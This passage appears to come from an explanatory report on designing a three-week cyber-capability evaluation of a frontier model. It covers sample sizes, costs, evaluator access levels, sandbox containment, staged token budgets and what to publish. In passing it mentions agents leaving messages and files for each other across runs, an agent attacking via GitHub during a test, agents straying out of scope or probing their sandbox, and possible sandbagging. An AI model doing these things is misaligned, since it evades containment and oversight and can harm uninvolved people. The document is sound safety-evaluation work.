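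For the imaginary firm, this rules out one obvious test, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and when AISI later tested a newer version of the model, it succeeded in 6 of 10. The simulated network is small and undefended, and the attacker starts inside it. A new leading model will probably do at least as well, so the developer would learn nothing new from another success.

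The firm therefore concentrates on two harder networks that it has already built. Both run detection software, and no released model has taken over either one in the firm's tests. Before the first run, the firm and the developer agree that the model will go only to security teams unless the firm can be 95% confident, for each network, that fewer than 10% of attempts succeed. Thirty attempts without a success just meet this standard. One success in thirty raises the upper limit to about 15%, which is too high.

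Under the same rule, the firm leaves out a study of how much the model helps beginners, because the study would take far longer than three weeks. The firm has to mention that gap in its report.

### Precautions that also improve the results

Safety and good measurement conflict less often than they seem to. Live monitoring stops a run that has gone wrong, and it can also reveal a faulty prompt within hours, while the firm still has time to fix it. Checking that each task has a solution removes one reason for agents to leave their scope. It also makes failures easier to interpret, because it rules out an unsolvable task as the cause.

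Keeping runs separate stops agents from leaving each other messages and files, as they did at OpenAI and AISI. This makes the agents less dangerous and gives the firm better grounds for treating its 30 attempts as independent.

If the firm counted runs that a monitor stopped as failed attacks, a model that kept straying out of scope would look less capable than it is. The firm should report these runs separately and repeat them where it can.

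These precautions take time that could go to broader testing. But a firm that skips them to fit in more runs makes its evaluations riskier and the results harder to interpret.

### What breadth costs

Running an agent once is usually cheap, but large evaluations need thousands of runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or just under $2 a run. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calculates that doing each run eight times to measure reliability would cost about $320,000.

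Tests vary widely in cost. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks was about $800. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), a single pass over one software benchmark can cost more than $2,200 with an expensive model. In *Video2World* (2026), coding agents build interactive simulations from videos. Running nine methods on its 222 tasks cost about $9,700 and took 1,044 hours of agent time.

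Evaluators can save money by running fewer tasks, but this works much better for question-and-answer tests than for agent tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that question-and-answer tests can be cut a hundredfold or more and still rank models in nearly the same order. Agent tests can be cut only 2 to 3.5 times, using a method that keeps the tasks that past agents solved 30% to 70% of the time. That method makes sense for comparing products, but it would be a poor choice for the imaginary firm because it drops the hardest tasks, where a new dangerous ability would show first.

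The best way to choose tasks also depends on the aim. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compared fourteen task-selection methods on ten agent benchmarks. Running a fifth of the tasks cut the cost of testing GPT 5.2 Codex on one benchmark from $225 to $47. Methods adapted from ordinary software testing gave better estimates of the overall success rate, while methods that asked an AI model to judge each task's difficulty found more failures. On the same benchmark, one of these difficulty-based methods found 53 failures on average, compared with about 27 for random selection. But a set of tasks chosen to expose failures makes a model look worse than it is, so it can't also provide a fair overall score.

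*EarlyEval* saves money by predicting a run's outcome and stopping the run early. On three ordinary agent benchmarks, this reduced costs substantially and largely preserved the ranking of agents. Stopping early is riskier when testing for dangerous capabilities, because models solved some of AISI's hacking tasks only after 10 million tokens, and a predictor trained on weaker agents might have ended those runs too soon.

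Precision is also expensive. Suppose each attempt on a defended network costs the firm $120. Showing that the success rate is below 10% on both networks takes 60 attempts with no successes, which cost $7,200. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 600 such attempts and cost $72,000, more than three times the firm's budget.

The cost of evaluations also limits who can check a developer's claims. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that lack of money now constrains academics, journalists and even government institutes more than lack of technical skill. It suggests that evaluators share full records of their runs so that others don't pay to repeat the same test. This would help with ordinary benchmarks, but much less with tests of dangerous abilities, because the records may be hazardous.

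### Time and access before release

Outside testers often get far less time than the 20 business days the EU code suggests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 got a week or less. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that the usual period had fallen from about five weeks to as little as five days (*AI's alarming new skill*).

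Developers have reasons to keep an evaluation short. A long one takes up their staff's time and can delay a launch, and the model may change so much in the meantime that customers get a different version from the one tested. But testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build their own scaffolds or rerun tests that failed, so they mostly find the obvious problems.

The access paper, which appeared in January 2026, proposes three levels of access so that evaluators and developers can say more exactly what they are asking for or offering:

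| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Minimum time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts, read replies and reasoning, switch filters off, use versions with fewer safeguards | 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also train the model further, change how it picks words, and see the probability of each word | 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
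| AL3 | Also inspect and change its internal activity, and train it in any way | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps in ability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

Each level also comes with more information about the model and the developer's own tests. The levels are the paper's interpretation of "appropriate" access in the EU code, which does not define them.

By this standard, the imaginary firm should get AL3, because a release decision depends on its results. But the developer offers only the kind of model access in AL1, for a week less than the minimum. The firm can still run a useful test, but it can't train the model further to look for hidden abilities, so it has only weak evidence against sandbagging.

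More access can partly make up for less time. An evaluator who can see the probability of each word needs fewer repeated runs to estimate how often a model gives a certain answer. This probably helps more with short questions than with hacking, where success may depend on thousands of steps. The paper also points out that extra information is of little use to evaluators without time to read it.

The disagreement over access is mostly about security. The access paper argues that AL2 is clearly within developers' reach, because evaluators can work through a controlled connection without holding the model, and that leaks by evaluators are unlikely. That looks somewhat optimistic since METR's disclosures in August, although the theft METR disclosed involved only public models. Hurel and colleagues describe a deadlock in which developers limit access for fear of leaks, so evaluators lack what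 they need for a proper test. They want the field to agree on access levels, each with its own security measures. This would ease the conflict, since a small firm could see what security it needs before asking for deeper access.

### Realism and containment

AISI gives the best argument for connecting a model to the internet during a test, which is that a capable human attacker would have a connection. The best argument against it is that letting a model loose on the internet "has a blast radius", as Canal puts it, meaning that a mistake can hurt people who have nothing to do with the test.

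The realism lost by testing a model offline matters only if the model fails. A model that takes over a defended network without internet access could very probably do so with it. It therefore makes sense to run the offline test first, and to consider connecting the model to the internet only if it fails and a success online would change the firm's decision.

Simulated services can restore some of the realism. The firm copies common hacking tools and a public database of known software flaws into the sandbox before the run, so the model can look things up without reaching anyone outside it. It also adds fake employees, played by another AI model, who read and answer email. But each step closer to the real world takes more money, time and expertise, according to the ladder of methods described in *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk about work at the think tank RAND.

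As a compromise between a sealed sandbox and an open connection, an evaluator can let the agent reach only listed addresses. AISI is now building detailed network controls of this kind into its simulated networks, which it already used in its other tests. However, an agent can still misuse a listed site. In AISI's incident, the agent carried out much of its attack on GitHub, which a list for downloading software might well include. A local copy of the software is safer, because an agent can't post messages to it.

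The firm chooses the sealed sandbox with local copies and no listed addresses. Three weeks is too short to build and check live controls for a connected test, and a rushed version would repeat the summer's mistakes.

### Drawing out ability without losing control

Elicitation and safety conflict because the steps that show a model's full ability also make a bad run more harmful. The firm wants to test a version of the model without refusals, using the best tools and a large token budget. The EU code supports such tests where appropriate, and Anthropic's August rules allow them under tighter containment.

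An evaluator can reduce the danger by not taking all the risks at once. The firm uses the version without refusals only in the sealed sandbox. If it ran a connected test, it would use the version with normal safeguards. It would learn less from that test about what someone could do with a stolen model, but it can study that without a live connection.

The firm also raises the token budget in steps. A few runs stop at 10 million tokens, and staff read the transcripts before raising the limit to 50 million and then to 100 million. If the agents start probing the sandbox at 50 million, the firm finds out before it runs 30 of them at 100 million.

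The right budget depends on the attacker. Willison (2026) quotes Drew Breunig, who concludes from AISI's results that defenders will have to use more tokens to find flaws than attackers use to exploit them. The firm's threat model is a criminal who wants a profit, so it stops at $120 an attempt and states that limit in its report.

### One number or a profile

The developer's managers want one number, but the network attack can be scored in at least two ways. In AISI's first test of The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps (69%), and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 (50%). Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 30% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 never did. The average number of steps is better for tracking progress, although the rate of complete attacks is closer to the harm.

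A score alone can also hide how much money was spent to get it. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a web-browsing test in which one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to publish a curve that shows success at each token budget, so that readers can see what an attacker could do with a little money or a lot.

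Getting this fuller picture adds almost nothing to the cost of an evaluation. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) gives security agents a spending limit and records when they solve each task, so the same runs show how many tasks they would have solved under any lower limit. The agents aren't told their limit, which keeps the comparison fair, although an agent told that it had little money might work differently.

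The firm opens its report with one sentence on whether the model met the agreed standard, followed by the curve and the stage-by-stage results. It doesn't combine them into an overall "cyber score" because nobody has agreed to act on one.

### Equal treatment or each model's best

The firm also wants to know whether the new model is much better than the best released one. Giving both the same prompts, tools and budget may favour one of them, even though it looks fair. Tuning the set-up for each model shows what each can do, but the results then partly reflect how much effort the testers put into each model.

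According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but whether they should also standardise the prompts and settings depends on whether they want to compare models or find out what one model can do.

Giving every model the same budget can also bias a comparison. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually lead by more when budgets are large, because they solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. A small shared budget can therefore hide a new model's lead. They recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range.

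The firm can afford to do both on its short challenges. It runs each model in the same plain set-up for the comparison, then runs the new model again in a tuned set-up to look for its limit. It must not compare the new model's tuned score with the old model's plain score, because that would count the firm's own tuning as progress in AI.

### What to publish

Canada's AI Safety Institute argues for openness by default in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, the government department that houses the institute. It makes exceptions for dangerous test questions, methods of getting around safeguards, and test sets that could leak into training data. It also distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and developers who need details to fix a problem.

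The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on tests of biological risk also proposes three tiers, and warns that publicity alone can do harm by drawing attention to ways of misusing AI. This is a weaker reason for secrecy about hacking, because criminals already know that AI can help them, but the details of a working attack may still need to be kept secret.

The firm divides its material like this:

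| Material | Public | Government institute | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion, margin of error, set-up and gaps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Success at each budget and stage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts and tools that drew out the most ability | General description | Yes | Yes |
| Transcripts from the short tuning challenges | A few, edited | Yes | Yes |
| The two defended networks and their solutions | No | Yes | No |

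The last row is about keeping the test valid for the next model. The Canadian institute warns that developers can use published tasks to generate similar training material, so holding back a few items isn't enough. How much to withhold is still debated. Because the model runs on the developer's computers, the contract also has to forbid the developer from keeping or training on what the agent reads.

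The firm should also disclose that the developer is paying it. Readers can't inspect the networks, so they depend more than usual on the firm's honesty and on the government institute that checks its work.

### The finished plan

The firm budgets $10 for each run on a short challenge, which is about what AISI paid on average with a limit of 50 million tokens. It allows $120 for each network run, twice AISI's highest price, because the token limit is twice as high.

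| Part of the plan | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trial runs on an undefended practice network | 10 | $1,200 |
| Tuning: six set-ups on 50 short challenges | 300 | $3,000 |
| Single skills: 40 unseen challenges, five runs each, best set-up | 200 | $2,000 |
| Comparison: the same 40 challenges, five runs each for the new and the old model, plain set-up | 400 | $4,000 |
| Whole attack: 30 runs on each defended network | 60 | $7,200 |
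| Reserve for runs spoiled by faults | – | $2,600 |
| **Total** | **970** | **$20,000** |

In the first week, staff check the isolation, confirm that people can take over both networks by the intended route, and tune the set-up. The final runs take up most of the second week. In the third week, staff read transcripts, repeat spoiled runs and write the report.

The firm does the final runs ten at a time because four people can't respond to 60 agents that all raise alarms on the same night. A monitor stops a suspicious run first and then calls a person. The firm could finish faster by doing more runs at once. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cut its testing time from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines in parallel.

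The firm and the developer also agree beforehand not to use the reserve to give the model a second chance. If one of 30 attempts succeeds, the firm will be tempted to buy about 20 more. If those all fail, the upper limit would drop to about 9% and the model would pass. But allowing this would raise the risk of clearing a model whose true rate is 10% from about 4% to about 6%.

Suppose that none of the 60 attempts succeeds. The firm can then write:

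> The tested version tried 30 times to take over each of two defended company networks and never succeeded. It worked offline, without its refusal training, and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Under these conditions, its success rate on each network is probably below 10%.

That claim is enough for the agreed rule, but it doesn't cover other networks, attacks with internet access, a skilled person directing the model, or a later version of the model. The comparison on short challenges can show a large jump over the old model but not a small one, since the margin of error on each score is up to about 15 percentage points.

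The result also doesn't show that the model would be of little use to criminals. If the true rate were just under 10%, someone who spent $3,600 attacking 30 similar companies could expect to get into about three of them. The developer may still decide to release the model, particularly if its safeguards work well, but the firm hasn't tested those.

A bad result would support a stronger conclusion. If the model took over one of the networks in 9 of 30 attempts, weak elicitation and the lack of internet access would only have lowered its success rate. The firm could therefore conclude that the model can carry out a whole attack on a defended network by itself, provided the transcripts show no cheating. It still couldn't say how often the model would succeed against real companies, whose networks are larger and have people watching them.

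### The same test in five days

Now suppose the developer brings the launch forward, leaving the firm five days and the same $20,000. The firm keeps the isolation checks, because the model is just as dangerous in a short test. It also keeps the trial runs and the reading of transcripts, but it has to give up the tuning and the comparison, which frees $7,000.

The firm could spend that money on 58 more attempts on the defended networks, which machines can run overnight, but these would only measure more precisely how often an untuned model succeeds. The developer needs to know how well the model does with a competent attacker's set-up. If all 118 attempts failed, the upper limit on the success rate for each network would fall from about 10% to about 5%. The rushed test would then look more reassuring than the three-week one, although it is worse evidence.

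The firm would do better to run the original 60 attempts and ask the developer for the prompts and tools that worked best in its own tests. This saves most of the week of tuning. The firm then relies on the company it is supposed to be checking, so it should also ask for a written statement that the developer's internal results don't contradict the firm's findings. The access paper reports that METR received such a statement from OpenAI.

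The firm should also change the decision rule. A successful attack should still count in full, since five days of work were enough to produce it, but finding no successful attack should now count as inconclusive. In that case, the developer can still release the model to vetted security teams on the new date while testing continues, but it has to wait for the rest of the evidence before releasing the model to everyone.
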